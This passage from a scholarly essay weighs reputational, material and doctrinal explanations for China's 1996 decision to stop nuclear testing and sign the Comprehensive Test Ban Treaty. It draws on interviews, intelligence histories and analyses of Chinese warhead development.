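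Gill and Medeiros found much the same in their own interviews in Beijing. They report that the Foreign Ministry argued that China's "international stature and image as a responsible great power" were at stake, and that the country needed a constructive position on the treaty to keep its room for diplomatic manoeuvre. The leadership accepted this argument and rejected the military's recommendation to continue testing. The CISAC account similarly refers to the delegation's "serious and responsible attitude". It says that China announced the halt to testing partly to raise international confidence that it would sign on schedule, and partly to show that it was adapting to a "world trend" towards cooperation and nuclear reductions.

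Officials who talk to foreign scholars have reasons to make their government look good, and the diplomats among them also had reasons to stress their own ministry's role. But an official who wanted to flatter the government would more likely have claimed a sincere commitment to disarmament than a worry about its image. The Foreign Ministry also used the argument about image in private, to win over the military leadership. That is better evidence of the leaders' motives than a speech in Geneva, although they may have decided for other reasons even if this argument won the debate.

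The ministry had other arguments besides image. Gill and Medeiros, again drawing on Sun, list several practical benefits that supporters of the treaty expected. Signing would show good faith on the disarmament promise in the NPT and so strengthen the effort to stop other states from getting nuclear weapons. It would also encourage further cuts by the United States and Russia and help create peaceful conditions for China's economic development. In the inequality, these benefits belong mostly to M. The interviews support the claim that image mattered, but they do not show that it was decisive on its own.

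### The pressure from abroad

China felt more exposed to foreign opinion in these years than before. The army had crushed the protests around Tiananmen Square in June 1989, and in the early and middle 1990s the government was trying to repair its reputation and take a larger part in world affairs. Gill and Medeiros date most of its constructive steps on arms control to this diplomatic offensive. Non-Western as well as Western states condemned the nuclear tests China carried out from 1993 onwards, and Ambrosetti singles out the non-Western criticism as a reason Chinese diplomats looked for compromises in Geneva.

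Some of the sharpest protests came from the countries closest to the test site at Lop Nor, in the far west of China. Between 1994 and 1996, the governments of Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Uzbekistan lodged formal protests and raised concerns about environmental damage. People also demonstrated at the Chinese embassies in the three capitals.

In early July 1996, China's president, Jiang Zemin, responded that China "fully understands the concerns of Central Asian states" about possible environmental effects, but that there was no evidence of any. Gill and Medeiros quote his remarks from a Reuters report of 5 July, whose headline was that Jiang had called for a test ban treaty. China carried out its last test just over three weeks later.

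Jiang's answer fits social influence better than persuasion. He acknowledged the complaint and pointed to the coming treaty, but he did not accept that the tests had done harm or cancel the remaining test. The government took the same approach in its moratorium statement later that month.

The pressure did not visibly stop any of the six tests that China carried out during the negotiations. Some analysts suggested that China called off another in the autumn of 1995, but they attributed this to the risk of losing more Japanese aid as well as to its neighbours' concern. A defender of Johnston could answer that governments condemned each test for a while and could forgive a state that had promised to stop, but would criticise a state for as long as it stayed outside the treaty. China seems to have understood this difference, since it announced its June 1996 test together with a promise of a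 moratorium.

Johnston's explanation fits the order of events less well. China promised in October 1993 to help conclude a treaty by 1996, and Gill and Medeiros infer that the leaders had decided in principle to sign by then or earlier. The Central Asian protests, the vote over testing at the United Nations and China's isolation as the last nuclear power still testing all came later, so they cannot have caused that decision. They can help explain why China kept its promise and dropped demands that had almost no support. The leaders may also have foreseen in 1993 that a refusal would isolate them. In January 1994 Zou Yunhua, an officer who served with the delegation in Geneva, was already calling a test ban "an inevitable development". But counting anticipated criticism as pressure makes the theory harder to test, because nobody can observe criticism that a government avoided.

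The 1993 pledge may also have meant less than it seemed to, because Gill and Medeiros suggest that China's leaders may have expected to find a way to keep testing after 1996. By August 1996 they could no longer expect that, but China signed anyway. On that reading, the hardest part of the decision came late, when the pressure was strongest.

There is less evidence that praise influences China than that criticism does. *status as a reward* endorses the point that rewards are not simply the reverse of penalties, and most of what is known about the test ban concerns criticism that China wanted to escape. A better example of the influence of praise comes from another part of China's security policy. In August 1995 the members of the ASEAN Regional Forum encouraged each other to publish statements of their defence policy. About three months later China issued a 34-page white paper on arms control,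 which contained little that was new. Current and former military officials told Gill and Medeiros that foreign governments had received it more warmly than many in Beijing had expected. Many Chinese diplomats then called for a fuller document, and China published one in July 1998, in time for that year's meeting of the forum.

In this case, approval came first and further cooperation followed, as Johnston's mechanism requires. But China gave up very little by publishing the white papers, so they show only that Chinese officials noticed praise and responded to it, not how much military capability the leaders would give up to get more.

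### Can status be separated from power?

Johnston's argument depends on separating A, the approval that leaders value for itself, from M, the material benefits of signing. Ambrosetti thinks there is no clear line between them. He admires the book's close study of diplomats at work but objects to its treatment of sensitivity to reputation as a kind of mental discomfort felt by officials who identify with their state. He argues that reputation also helps particular elites obtain material resources through state institutions. A Foreign Ministry that makes China look responsible may gain staff, budget and influence at home. A state with a good name may find it easier to attract investment, win votes in international bodies or keep trade disputes from escalating. If leaders wanted approval for such reasons, much of A should be counted as M.

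His objection also applies to the audience. Johnston treats international disapproval as arising from shared norms, but powerful states can help to organise it by lobbying others to speak up, sponsoring resolutions and making clear that they will remember who stayed silent. China may then have reacted more to the power behind the criticism than to the number of critics. Gill and Medeiros give this some support, concluding that China's wish for fairly good relations with the United States was a key factor in several of its arms control decisions.

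One of Johnston's own arguments shows how difficult the separation is. China fired missiles into the waters around Taiwan in 1995 and 1996, during the test ban talks, and this badly damaged its relations with Washington. Johnston weighs these launches together with China's more conciliatory steps when he estimates what material gains it could expect from the United States. He seems to infer that a government eager for American favours would not have provoked a crisis over Taiwan at the same time. Ambrosetti replies that other parts of the military or government may have pushed for the launches, perhaps for a domestic audience and on a timetable unrelated to the talks. If so, the launches are weak evidence of why China signed the treaty.

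Ambrosetti is right that the two motives overlap, and the Foreign Ministry's own list of arguments, which ranged from image to economic development, supports this. But an important part of Johnston's explanation holds even if the motives are not wholly separate. Even if China's leaders valued a good reputation partly because they expected it to bring benefits later, they were responding to a diffuse and uncertain benefit, which no other government had promised and which would have come through the opinions of many states. That process differs from a bargain in which one state offers aid or threatens sanctions, and it would call for different tactics. Anyone trying to win China's consent would try to assemble a broad group of supporters that included developing countries, and would spend less effort on working out what to offer China in return.

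The identity of the critics also supports Johnston's argument. Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Uzbekistan were poor, had been independent for less than five years, and could do little to punish China. If disapproval worked only through power, Beijing could have ignored them, yet China's president replied to them publicly. The reply is weak evidence, because China gave up nothing by replying, had practical reasons to want calm on its western border, and could use developing countries' votes at the United Nations on other questions. Still, if only power mattered, we would expect China to have cared mainly about the United States and Japan, and the record shows a wider concern.

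### What would count against Johnston

Archival records could seriously weaken his theory. If minutes showed that China's leaders agreed to sign only after the weapons scientists reported having the data they needed, and that the leaders hardly discussed the country's image, then the Foreign Ministry's argument was at most a convenient justification. A document tying the signature to a specific American or Japanese concession would weaken the theory just as much. China has not opened such records, so for now the theory depends on officials' memories.

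The theory can also be tested on other cases. If praise and blame grow with the audience, China should give way more often when a large and legitimate group of states is watching. China refused to join the Ottawa Convention on landmines and resisted criticism of its human rights record, and Johnston discusses both as possible counterexamples. Ambrosetti finds his account of why criticism was weaker in these cases one of the most useful parts of the book. The reasoning becomes circular, however, if a scholar judges the strength of an audience by whether China gave in, because then no refusal can contradict the theory. One has to assess the audience beforehand, for example by counting the states that support a treaty and checking whether the other major powers and the developing countries are among them.

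India is difficult to reconcile with the status explanation. It faced almost the same audience in 1996 and had called for a test ban long before China did, yet it rejected the treaty. Pressure from a large audience is evidently not enough to make a state sign. India could claim to be defending the principle of disarmament, and a government that believes it holds the moral high ground may find isolation easier to bear. China could not make that claim because it was one of the nuclear powers. This defence of the theory is plausible, but it makes the outcome depend on how leaders see their own role, which outsiders can rarely establish in advance.

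A last way to check Johnston's explanation is to look at conduct that other governments cannot see. Social influence leaves beliefs unchanged, so a state that holds back only to win approval has little reason to do so when nobody can detect a breach. If China kept to zero yield even in experiments too small for foreign sensors to detect, something besides the fear of blame was restraining it. Secret tests at very low yields would be consistent with the explanation, provided China expected them to stay secret.

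## The explanation from material interests

Johnston's explanation works only if China lost more than it gained materially by signing. A sceptic can answer that the losses were small, or that the gains were larger than Johnston allows, so China's leaders could have signed without caring what anyone thought of them. In the inequality A + M > C, this means that M alone exceeded C.

Four separate claims could support the view that China signed out of material interest. The first is that China gave up little by signing, because it had already tested the warheads it needed. The other three concern material incentives to sign: the ban held back China's rivals, further tests would have lost China foreign aid and goodwill, and the United States offered technical help. Commentators often combine these claims, although evidence for one may count against another. For instance, if China had already tested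 everything it needed, it would have stopped without any inducement.

### The warheads China had by 1996

China seems to have used its last tests mainly to develop new warheads. *Chinese Nuclear Testing and Warhead Development* (Medalia, 1997) compared the yields and locations of China's tests using unclassified CIA data. Among the tests of 100 kilotons or less, most before 1972 yielded around 20 kilotons, and most from 1972 to 1992 yielded 10 or less. From 1993 the yields rose well above 20. These higher yields could fit warheads for submarines, mobile missiles or missiles that carry several warheads each.

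The test locations also point to weapons development. At Lop Nor, China tested in a mountainous western area, probably in horizontal tunnels, and in a flatter eastern area, probably in vertical shafts. The United States used tunnels almost entirely to test how well military equipment withstands a nuclear explosion, and preferred the cheaper shafts for developing weapons. Seven of China's nine tests in the 1990s took place in the eastern area. This inference depends on China having used its tunnels and shafts much as the United States did. Medalia grants that China, with so few tests, may have used the tunnels for several purposes at once, but he thinks this is less likely for the shafts.

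Much more detail has come from Hui Zhang, a physicist who trained in Beijing and now works at Harvard. Zhang, in *The Untold Story of China's Nuclear Weapon Development and Testing*, used Chinese-language sources to reconstruct the purpose of every test from 1964 to 1996 (46, by his count). Schneider (2026), in *Covert Nuclear Testing and the Enormous Increase in Chinese Nuclear Weapons Capability*, reports what Zhang found about two warheads:

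- The "535", which China tested in 1992, weighed 210 kilograms and yielded 425 kilotons. China developed it for the DF-31, a mobile intercontinental missile.
- The "5×5", which China developed between 1992 and 1996, weighed 95 kilograms and yielded 95 kilotons. It was meant for the larger DF-41. The name is Zhang's own, because he does not know the official one.

An earlier outside estimate put the weight of Chinese warheads around 1990 at about 500 kilograms. If Zhang is right, China had a warhead weighing less than half that by 1992, and by 1996 it had one light enough for a missile to carry several. Xue Bencheng, a Chinese weapons designer, called a 1996 test "a great spanning leap" for miniaturisation, and Zhang links that test and several before it to the 5×5.

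The seismic evidence is consistent with this but cannot confirm it. The Wisconsin Project's *China's Nuclear Update* (1999) gives yields of 40 to 80 kilotons for the test of October 1993, 10 to 100 for that of June 1994 and 40 to 150 for that of October 1994. The last two ranges include 95 kilotons, but ranges this wide would fit many designs. Schneider has argued for renewed American testing, so he has a reason to stress how good Chinese warheads are. But Zhang disagrees with him on several points and reached the figures independently.

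### Had China finished?

In June 1993, four months before China pledged to help conclude a treaty by 1996, six Americans met about 25 Chinese experts at a weapons research institute in Beijing. The Natural Resources Defense Council's *The Comprehensive Test Ban* records that the Americans asked whether China could finish testing by 1996. Chen Xueyin, a senior weapons scientist, replied that his colleagues were working on insensitive high explosives, which are less likely to go off in an accident, and needed more tests: "Not very many. Only a few." The scientists were unsure whether they could finish by 1996, but they said they did not want to go on testing indefinitely.

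China then carried out seven more tests. That is more than a few, but Chen's forecast was roughly right, and he made it before the outcome was known. His reason for the tests is harder to reconcile with Zhang's account, because he spoke of safer explosives and did not mention lighter warheads. The tests may have served both purposes, or Chen may have told his visitors only the less sensitive one.

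Some work was still unfinished in 1996. Schneider reports Zhang as saying that China was also developing a higher-yield warhead, which used the 5×5's new primary and would have weighed less than the 535. The weapons scientists also objected to stopping. So C was not zero, even if it was much lower than outsiders assumed at the time.

Whether China had "enough" also depended on what its leaders wanted the weapons for. *The Bomb is Back* (Zhao 2026), a review of Zhang's book and two others, describes how Deng Xiaoping and other senior officials ended work on two types of tactical warhead. They also chose not to deploy a neutron bomb, which releases more of its energy as radiation and less as blast, although China had developed one by 1988. They thought weapons so easy to use did not suit a country that needed to concentrate on deterrence. At the Beijing meeting, Robert Norris of the American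 delegation suggested that China had tested so little because it had so few types of warhead. Hu Side, deputy director of the Chinese weapons laboratories, said he personally agreed.

The 535 and the 5×5 might well have been enough for leaders who wanted a force that could survive an attack and retaliate, but probably not for the officers who favoured limited deterrence, with its wider range of nuclear options. The treaty also left China free to build more of the weapons it already had. *Prospects for Chinese Nuclear Force Modernization* estimated that in 1996 China had the technical capacity for a force two to three times the size of its existing one.

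### China's 1999 statement and the Cox Report

In July 1999 the State Council, China's cabinet, published a statement that China had independently mastered neutron bomb design and the miniaturisation of nuclear weapons in the 1970s and 1980s. Gill and Medeiros suggest that, if this is true, confidence in the arsenal may have made it easier for China's political leaders to sign the test ban.

Other evidence supports part of the statement. A 2015 history from the press of the American military's National Defense University counts five tests between 1982 and 1984 related to the neutron bomb and miniaturisation. A test on 19 December 1984 achieved what the weapons scientists called a "principles breakthrough". But if China had fully mastered miniaturisation in the 1980s, it is hard to see why it needed the tests of the 1990s, which both Medalia and Zhang connect with lighter warheads. Most likely,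 the scientists proved the principle in the 1980s and turned it into usable warheads in the following decade. If so, China still had much to lose from a ban in 1990, but much less by the summer of 1996.

The government also had a motive for giving early dates, because it was answering an accusation of theft. In May 1999 a select committee of the US House of Representatives had published the Cox Report on Chinese acquisition of American technology. The committee concluded that China had stolen classified information on seven American warheads, including the W-88, which is carried by the Trident D-5 submarine missile. It considered the W-88 the most sophisticated American strategic warhead, and said China might also have obtained secret computer codes from the American weapons laboratories.

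If the accusation is right, it strengthens the claim that China gave up little by accepting a ban. A stolen design could have reduced the number of tests China needed, and stolen codes could have helped it maintain or modify warheads after testing ended.

Few who have examined the matter deny that China spied. According to the National Security Archive's *DIA Scoops Cox Report* (1999), American defence intelligence had described Chinese nuclear espionage in an estimate of April 1984. Reed (2008), in *The Chinese nuclear tests, 1964–1996*, lists intelligence gathering among the causes of China's rapid progress, along with intellectual rigour and hard work. The dispute is about how much the spying helped. In a damage assessment completed in April 1999, seven American intelligence agencies and an outside panel concluded that espionage had "probably accelerated" China's work on future weapons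 but had led to no apparent modernisation of its deployed strategic forces (Los Angeles Times, 1999).

Schneider thinks China's 535 warhead could be an adaptation of the American W88, and its 5×5 warhead an adaptation of the American W76. He cites Zhang's estimates that the 535 is 80 per cent as efficient as the W88 and the 5×5 is 90 per cent as efficient as the W76. But Zhang largely denies that espionage brought China significant benefits. Medalia notes that, because of the technology, every nuclear state follows much the same path, so similar performance is weak evidence of copying. Gill and Medeiros, writing soon after the Cox Report, thought it unclear what China had stolen and how much.

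The origin of the designs matters less to the decision to sign than the dispute over it suggests. China would have had to build even a stolen design with its own materials and skills, and according to Zhang it tested the 535 in 1992 and worked on the 5×5 until 1996. It therefore had tested warheads by the time it signed, whoever first designed them. The computer codes would matter more, because they affect what China could do after signing, but the committee said only that China "may have" acquired them.

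### What the ban did to China's rivals

A ban that applied to everyone could also make China safer by restraining other countries. The Foreign Ministry made this argument at home, and it is somewhat persuasive in the case of the United States and Russia. Both had stopped testing years before 1996, so the ban could only keep them from resuming, but that still had some value. In 1992 the US Congress had allowed up to 15 more tests before the end of September 1996 and prohibited testing after that date, unless another country tested first. Christopher Paine of the Natural Resources Defense Council told his Chinese hosts in 1993 that if China tested after 1996, the United States, Britain, France and Russia would all do the same. By stopping its own tests, China removed the most obvious reason for the United States to resume.

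Renewed American testing could have produced new kinds of weapons. At the same meeting, Ray Kidder, a retired physicist from the Livermore laboratory, tabulated the uses of test explosions of different sizes. He estimated that about one kiloton would be enough to develop tactical nuclear weapons and nuclear-powered beam weapons, and to test the primary of a larger warhead at reduced yield. Chen also warned that tests below one kiloton could have great military significance. A zero-yield treaty prohibited these small tests as well as larger ones.

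Later events support this part of the argument. According to Schneider, the United States has not improved the yield-to-weight ratio of its warheads since 1992, nor developed advanced weapons with tailored effects. He considers this a serious mistake, which makes his account useful evidence of what China gained. He also thinks that China kept improving its own warheads through secret tests, but that is a separate and disputed claim.

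But the freeze left the United States with better warheads and far more of them. Chen expected American and Russian arsenals to remain about ten times the size of those of Britain, France and China even after 2003, and said a ban could only freeze that imbalance. It would also not stop the missile defences that worried Chinese strategists. Several of the Chinese experts thought a promise of no first use mattered more than a test ban. One, Du Shuhua, thought China could consider stopping its tests by a fixed date if all the nuclear powers made such a promise. They never did, but China still signed. So the people best placed to judge the technical gain did not seem to value it highly, although they worked for the laboratories and had an interest in further tests.

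In South Asia, a ban offered China a narrower benefit. Without further tests, India could build crude fission bombs, as Chen said South Africa and Israel had done, but not reliable hydrogen bombs. Paine suggested to his hosts that holding India back would suit China.

By September 1996 China could not count on this benefit, because India had rejected the treaty and Pakistan was withholding its signature. At most, China could hope that a treaty with almost universal support would make testing politically harder for both countries.

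This did not deter India or Pakistan for long. In May 1998 India announced five tests, including one of a 43-kiloton thermonuclear device, and Pakistan announced six later that month. In *Chinese Perspectives on the South Asian Nuclear Tests*, Zou (1999), who had helped negotiate the test ban for China, described Pakistan as the immediate target of Indian defence strategy and China as its long-term target. Western analysts have questioned the number and size of the explosions, so India may have learned less about hydrogen bombs than it said. The treaty may also have kept both series of tests short, but nobody knows how often the two countries would have tested without it.

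The treaty could not take effect without India. This limited China's risk, since a government that doubted India would ever join could expect to give up less by signing. But the rule also let India block the treaty, which weakened the restraint China wanted to place on India. On balance, China could expect a real but uncertain gain from American restraint and a small gain from Indian restraint.

### Japan's aid and the price of further tests

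Japan's government was the only one known to have cut off money because of China's tests. After the explosion of May 1995, it suspended the grant portion of its aid. According to a CIA briefing from that month, summarised in *U.S. Intelligence on Russian and Chinese Nuclear Testing Activities, 1990-2000* (Richelson 2006), the pressure for a cut came from the Japanese public and the prime minister's coalition partners. In August the Japanese parliament passed a resolution against the tests, and the government froze grants for the rest of the year.

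Japan kept its low-interest yen loans in place, although they made up most of its official funding for China. Gill and Medeiros report that it considered suspending them too after the test of July 1996 but took no action. By then China had announced its moratorium, so there was no further test to prevent. In late 1996, after China had signed the treaty, the two governments began negotiating loans of about $5.3 billion for 1996 to 1998. On 28 March 1997 Japan's foreign minister said that grants would resume.

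No published evidence shows that Japan promised the yen loans in return for China's signature, although the sequence looks like a punishment followed by a reward. This was Japan's fourth package of yen loans to China, so the two governments might well have negotiated one anyway.

The loans came to almost $1.8 billion a year. If China had gone on testing twice a year and lost all the loans as a result, each test would have cost it nearly $900 million in loans. The real loss would have been smaller, because China had to repay the money and so would have lost only the benefit of the low interest rate and long repayment period. If that benefit was worth half of the sum lent, a share chosen only for illustration, each test would have cost roughly $440 million.

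No comparable figure exists for the value to China of what it learned from a test. Its leaders had been willing to spend heavily on nuclear weapons, which took more than half of China's spending on defence research and development between 1965 and 1979, according to a report cited by Zhao. No other state would sell China a proven warhead light enough for several to fit on one missile. A country that still lacked such a warhead might reasonably have accepted even the loss of the loans to keep testing.

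China's conduct fits this. It carried out three more tests after Japan first suspended the grants, so it evidently valued finishing the series more than the money. The only sign that the freeze changed anything is the report that China called off a test in the autumn of 1995 partly to avoid further cuts, and that report is hard to check. In November even the CIA was still weighing three explanations for a probable event at Lop Nor in early September.

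Aid would have mattered more to China once it had completed its test series. China would probably have learned less from an extra test in 1997 than from the tests of 1995 and 1996, and the test might have put Japan's loans at risk as well as its grants. Japan's money therefore helps to explain why China did not look for reasons to resume testing, but it cannot explain the pledge of October 1993, which China made 19 months before Japan suspended any aid.

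### Perry's offer of computer simulation

The best-known story of a side payment concerns William Perry, the US defense secretary, who visited Beijing in October 1994, partly to persuade China to stop testing. According to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S., China to Share Details of Military Plans*, he offered to share computer technology that simulates nuclear tests. The report did not describe the offer as a payment for signing the treaty.

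Perry himself was more cautious. He told a news conference that he and senior Chinese officials had talked about simulation as a way to remove the need for tests. "We discussed the possibility of exchanging information in that field," he said, adding that this would be a positive step to the extent that it did not compromise security. The Los Angeles Times' *China Plans ‘a Few More’ Nuclear Tests* (1994), which quotes him, also cites a senior official in the Chinese Foreign Ministry. The official said China was interested, but states without nuclear weapons would probably object that sharing such methods was another form of proliferation, so the idea might be technically feasible but politically impossible.

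A more definite version of the story appeared later, in a 1999 opinion piece in The Japan Times, which cited a New York Times report that Perry had offered China simulation technology in exchange for its signature. The writer had assumed that China must have seen a technical breakthrough coming, since its weapons programme was otherwise unfinished, and the offer seemed to supply one. Accounts from the time of the visit support only a discussion about exchanging information, with no stated condition and no agreement.

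There is no public evidence that the United States delivered anything. The Cox committee was looking for such transfers, and a handover of simulation technology would have been an obvious subject for it, but it alleged instead that China might have stolen computer codes. President Jimmy Carter had earlier alarmed the State Department by offering Deng help with China's underground testing, according to *The Test Ban Challenge* (Burr 2010). That precedent makes Perry's proposal easier to believe, but it also suggests that a real transfer would have met strong resistance.

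Even a generous transfer could not have replaced China's own tests, because a simulation has to be checked against data from real explosions. The offer might even have given China a reason to carry out its remaining tests first. Chinese scientists had shown an interest in the subject well before Perry arrived. At the 1993 meeting, one of them asked whether simulation would let the United States guarantee its weapons without testing. Richard Garwin, an American physicist and longtime government adviser, explained that a laboratory could keep its skills under a ban by documenting how it made each weapon, continuing non-nuclear experiments and running new computer models of old tests. This was general advice from a private visitor, but the public record shows no other American help to China in doing without tests.

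The timing also counts against a bargain. In the week of Perry's visit, the Foreign Ministry official told reporters that China had already "made a political decision" to stop testing once it signed the treaty. The official said a different American concession would help, a commitment to no first use, but China never received it.

### Testing until it had enough

The four claims are strongest together, if C can change over time. Each successful test brought China closer to the warheads it wanted and so made the next test less valuable. The benefits of signing did not fall in the same way, and some grew as the other nuclear powers stopped testing. On this view, China tested until C fell below what it would gain from signing, and then took credit for giving up tests it no longer needed much.

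Much of the record fits this explanation. In February 1993, according to the intelligence papers that Richelson collected, American analysts reported that China planned to speed up its tests because of growing pressure for a ban in 1996. In September 1994 the CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency titled a joint memorandum *Racing Against a Comprehensive Test Ban*. In other papers from 1994 and 1995, analysts considered whether delays at the test site might affect China's willingness to join. Large parts of these documents are still secret, so outsiders cannot judge how good the evidence behind them was. But they show that American intelligence believed China's test programme had a schedule, and that China's attitude to the treaty depended partly on completing it.

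Chinese officials spoke in similar terms. In June 1993 the scientists wanted only a few more tests, and in October 1994 the Foreign Ministry official also spoke of a few more and called 1996 an artificial date. The pledge to conclude a treaty by 1996 left time for these tests, and China stopped testing soon after what its own designers regarded as a great advance.

The claim that China stopped testing because it had tested enough is circular if the only evidence that it had tested enough is that it stopped. The forecasts of 1993 and 1994 help because they were made before China stopped, and Zhang's work on the individual tests helps too. But the unfinished higher-yield warhead shows that the programme had not reached a natural end in 1996. Leaders in Beijing decided that the remaining work could be given up, and no document yet available shows whether they did so because the scientists had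 met their main goals or because the deadline had arrived.

The account also has to explain why China signed a treaty of unlimited duration. Once it had finished testing, China could have stopped without signing, as Britain had done in 1991, and kept its freedom to start again. Part of the reason for signing was security, since only a treaty could commit the other nuclear powers. The rest was the credit China would get, which had value only if its leaders wanted other governments' approval or expected to benefit from it later. Even the strongest material explanation therefore leaves some room for A. It differs from Johnston's explanation mainly over how large C still was in 1996, and so over how much of the decision the desire for approval has to explain.

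## The explanation from China's own approach to arms control

Under both explanations so far, the test ban ran against Chinese policy, so China needed approval or some material gain before it would sign. Johnston held that view during the talks. From evidence up to the autumn of 1995, he wrongly predicted that China would cooperate enough to improve its image but would not commit itself to a ban in 1996 if that held back its weapons. Gallagher (2019), in *China on Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Strategic Stability*, recalls this forecast and argues that the treaty suited ideas China already held about what nuclear weapons are for. In the inequality, such ideas lower C, because leaders who want only enough weapons to retaliate lose less by giving up better ones.

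Scholars disagree about what those ideas were, and each side can cite the statement China issued after its first nuclear test in 1964. In it, China pledged not to use nuclear weapons first and, as Rust (2025) points out in *Could China's New Nuclear Weapons Signal a New Era of Arms Control?*, called the 1963 test ban a "big fraud". Gallagher's account builds on the promise of restraint, while Wu Riqiang, a Tsinghua University professor who once designed missiles, gives more weight to the suspicion.

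### Waiting for the superpowers to change

Gallagher, a researcher at the University of Maryland, writes that American officials have mostly wanted arms control to include numerical limits, detailed verification and openness about weapons, while Chinese officials have put more value on broad declarations of intent, rules of behaviour and self-restraint. In her account, Chinese officials see nuclear weapons as useful only for countering nuclear attack and nuclear coercion, a purpose that calls for "the minimum means of retaliation". She also reads the Chinese military writings on limited deterrence differently from Johnston. She thinks they describe ways to show resolve after a nuclear attack and so deter further ones, rather than a plan for gaining an advantage in a nuclear war.

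A test ban fits these preferences better than a ceiling on warheads would, because it applies the same rule to every state and does not require any state to reveal how many weapons it owns.

Gallagher argues that China and the United States each cooperate when an agreement makes sense by their own reasoning, and that China has done so when its leaders believed the other nuclear powers were moving towards its ideas. She does not claim that China is the more peaceful of the two. In 1982, China offered to join reduction talks once the superpowers had halved their arsenals and permanently stopped testing, improving and producing nuclear weapons. China would then stop all three as well. These terms were known as "three stops and one reduction". China had therefore publicly stated its conditions for giving up testing 14 years before it signed the treaty.

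The superpowers then changed course. In 1985 they jointly declared that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought", which sounded to China like an endorsement of keeping nuclear weapons only for retaliation. In 1987 they agreed to eliminate their intermediate-range missiles, and in 1991 they agreed to make large cuts in long-range weapons. That year they also promised to bring their land- and sea-based tactical weapons home, including American ones in South Korea. According to Gallagher, Chinese officials concluded that the superpowers had essentially met the terms of 1982 and that China now had to take a major step of its own. Most importantly, they judged that China could deter nuclear threats without further tests in a world where arms control would matter more.

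The timing, which is a weak point in Johnston's explanation, favours this one, because the superpowers changed their policies before China made its pledge in October 1993.

It is less clear that Chinese officials saw those changes as Gallagher describes. According to notes published by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), the Chinese side complained at the June 1993 meeting in Beijing that the American-Russian reduction treaties did not limit warheads in storage or even require the two countries to destroy the missiles. The United States would therefore keep a great capacity to fight a nuclear war, and it still refused to rule out using nuclear weapons first. Russia withdrew its own no-first-use promise the same year. Chinese experts knew that China's terms had been at best partly met.

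Gallagher could reply that the direction of change was what counted, and that scientists from the weapons laboratories had a stake in finding the change inadequate. But nobody outside the leadership knows whether China's leaders shared the scientists' doubts. Her most important reason also overlaps with the material explanation, since in both accounts China stopped testing when it had tested enough. Gallagher, however, traces the leaders' idea of "enough" to their view of what the weapons were for.

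### The reasons China gave

The fullest official reasoning comes from Zou Yunhua, a senior colonel who served in Geneva as a negotiator and verification expert. According to CISAC's summary of Zou's account, signing was consistent with China's long-standing call for the "complete prohibition and thorough destruction" of nuclear weapons. It also followed from China's policies of self-defence and no first use, and China already had an effective force for self-defence. China's priority was economic development, which required a peaceful environment.

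These reasons fit together. A state that intends only to retaliate needs a limited force, and once it has one it can stop testing and spend its money elsewhere. It can also present the end of testing as a step towards abolishing nuclear weapons.

China had given some of these reasons before it signed, so it did not invent them afterwards. In a November 1995 white paper, China's State Council Information Office (1995) wrote that the country needed peace to "devote itself completely" to modernisation. Zou uses almost the same words. When the government announced its nuclear test of 8 June 1996, it described a test ban as part of the process of abolishing nuclear weapons (Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Statement of the Ministry of Foreign Affairs*, 1996). The repeated wording also suggests that Zou was passing on an agreed official position, which makes the account less useful as independent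 evidence of the leaders' motives.

Most of these reasons also do not easily explain the timing. China called for abolition both when it rejected the 1963 treaty and when it signed the 1996 one, and it had promised no first use since 1964, so neither position can by itself explain the change of policy. The priority on the economy was newer. Gallagher reports that military spending fell from 4.6 to 2.1 per cent of national product between 1978 and 1984, after Deng Xiaoping judged a world war unlikely, but China kept testing until 1996. Of the reasons Zou gives, only the quality of China's existing nuclear force clearly changed in the 1990s.

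The Chinese scholar Fan Jishe reaches a similar judgement about China's related policy on the spread of nuclear weapons. In a chapter of *Understanding Chinese Nuclear Thinking* (edited by Li and Zhao, 2016), he describes a persistent idealism in that policy, including its call to abolish them. He finds that this idealism influenced decisions less than national security and economic interests did.

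### Arms control for the weaker side

Wu (2025), in *Keeping Pace with the Times*, traces China's approach to arms control to its past weakness. The United States threatened China with nuclear weapons during the Korean War and two crises over Taiwan, and the Soviet Union did so in 1969. Wu identifies three features of the resulting tradition. China uses arms control to protect the modernisation of its forces, puts building military capability before reassuring others and reducing risks, and keeps a high level of secrecy.

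Test bans did much to shape this outlook. Wu (2025) explains in *Why Isn't China Interested in Nuclear Risk Reduction?* that China came to expect the superpowers to carry out all the tests they needed and then write treaties to restrict everyone else. He sees the CTBT in much the same way, arguing that it froze the gap in testing experience and so locked China's programme "at a low technical level", above all in the reliability of its warheads and the design of new ones.

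In his article, Wu does not explain why a government whose main aim was to protect its modernisation signed a treaty that limited it. One explanation consistent with his account is that the treaty left China free to do what mattered most. It could still build more warheads, put them on better missiles and hide them, without having to tell anyone what it had. China had also had time to test during the talks.

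Sha Zukang, China's former chief negotiator on the test ban, said in a September 2021 speech that the talks "gained the necessary time for our nuclear testing program to be completed". He also said that arms control diplomacy must help modernise the country's defences, and that arms control is "by no means the same as disarmament". The speech appears in English in Pekingnology's *Senior ex-diplomat suggests fine-tuning China's nuclear weapons policy*.

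Sha was speaking 25 years later to Chinese arms control officials, at a time of open hostility with Washington, and had reason to present the treaty as a victory for the armed forces. "Completed" is also an overstatement, because the scientists had to leave some work unfinished. But few people were better placed to know what the delegation was trying to do, and his remark agrees with the forecasts that Chinese scientists and officials made in 1993 and 1994. It is the best direct evidence for the view that China could accept the treaty because it came late enough and left enough unrestricted.

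According to the Acronym Institute, every nuclear-weapon state went into the talks with a strategy for protecting its arsenal from the treaty's effects, so this way of thinking was not necessarily unique to China.

### Inspections, satellites and secrecy

China accepted that a test ban needed verification, but it worried about who would control the evidence. In the speech of 6 June 1996 reported by the United Nations, Sha argued that requests for on-site inspections should be based mainly on data from the International Monitoring System, because the treaty's secretariat would calibrate and certify the stations. China regarded inspections as a last resort. By August, Sha complained that the supposed compromises in the draft met the needs only of "certain countries possessing advanced verification technologies", according to the United Nations' *United States Calls on Disarmament Conference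 to Accept Draft Nuclear Test-Ban Treaty* (1996).

A powerful state could choose which suspicious events to report, and it could also use an inspection to spy. An earthquake or a mining blast near a missile base could look suspicious and bring inspectors to the area.

Losing secrecy would hurt China more than its rivals, as Wu explains in a chapter on nuclear transparency in Li and Zhao's edited book. The United States and Russia could reveal the positions of their missiles because they had so many, and Britain and France could publish totals because they always kept a quiet submarine at sea. China had a small force, usually kept its land-based missiles off alert and could not build quiet submarines. It had to rely on attackers doubting that they had found every weapon.

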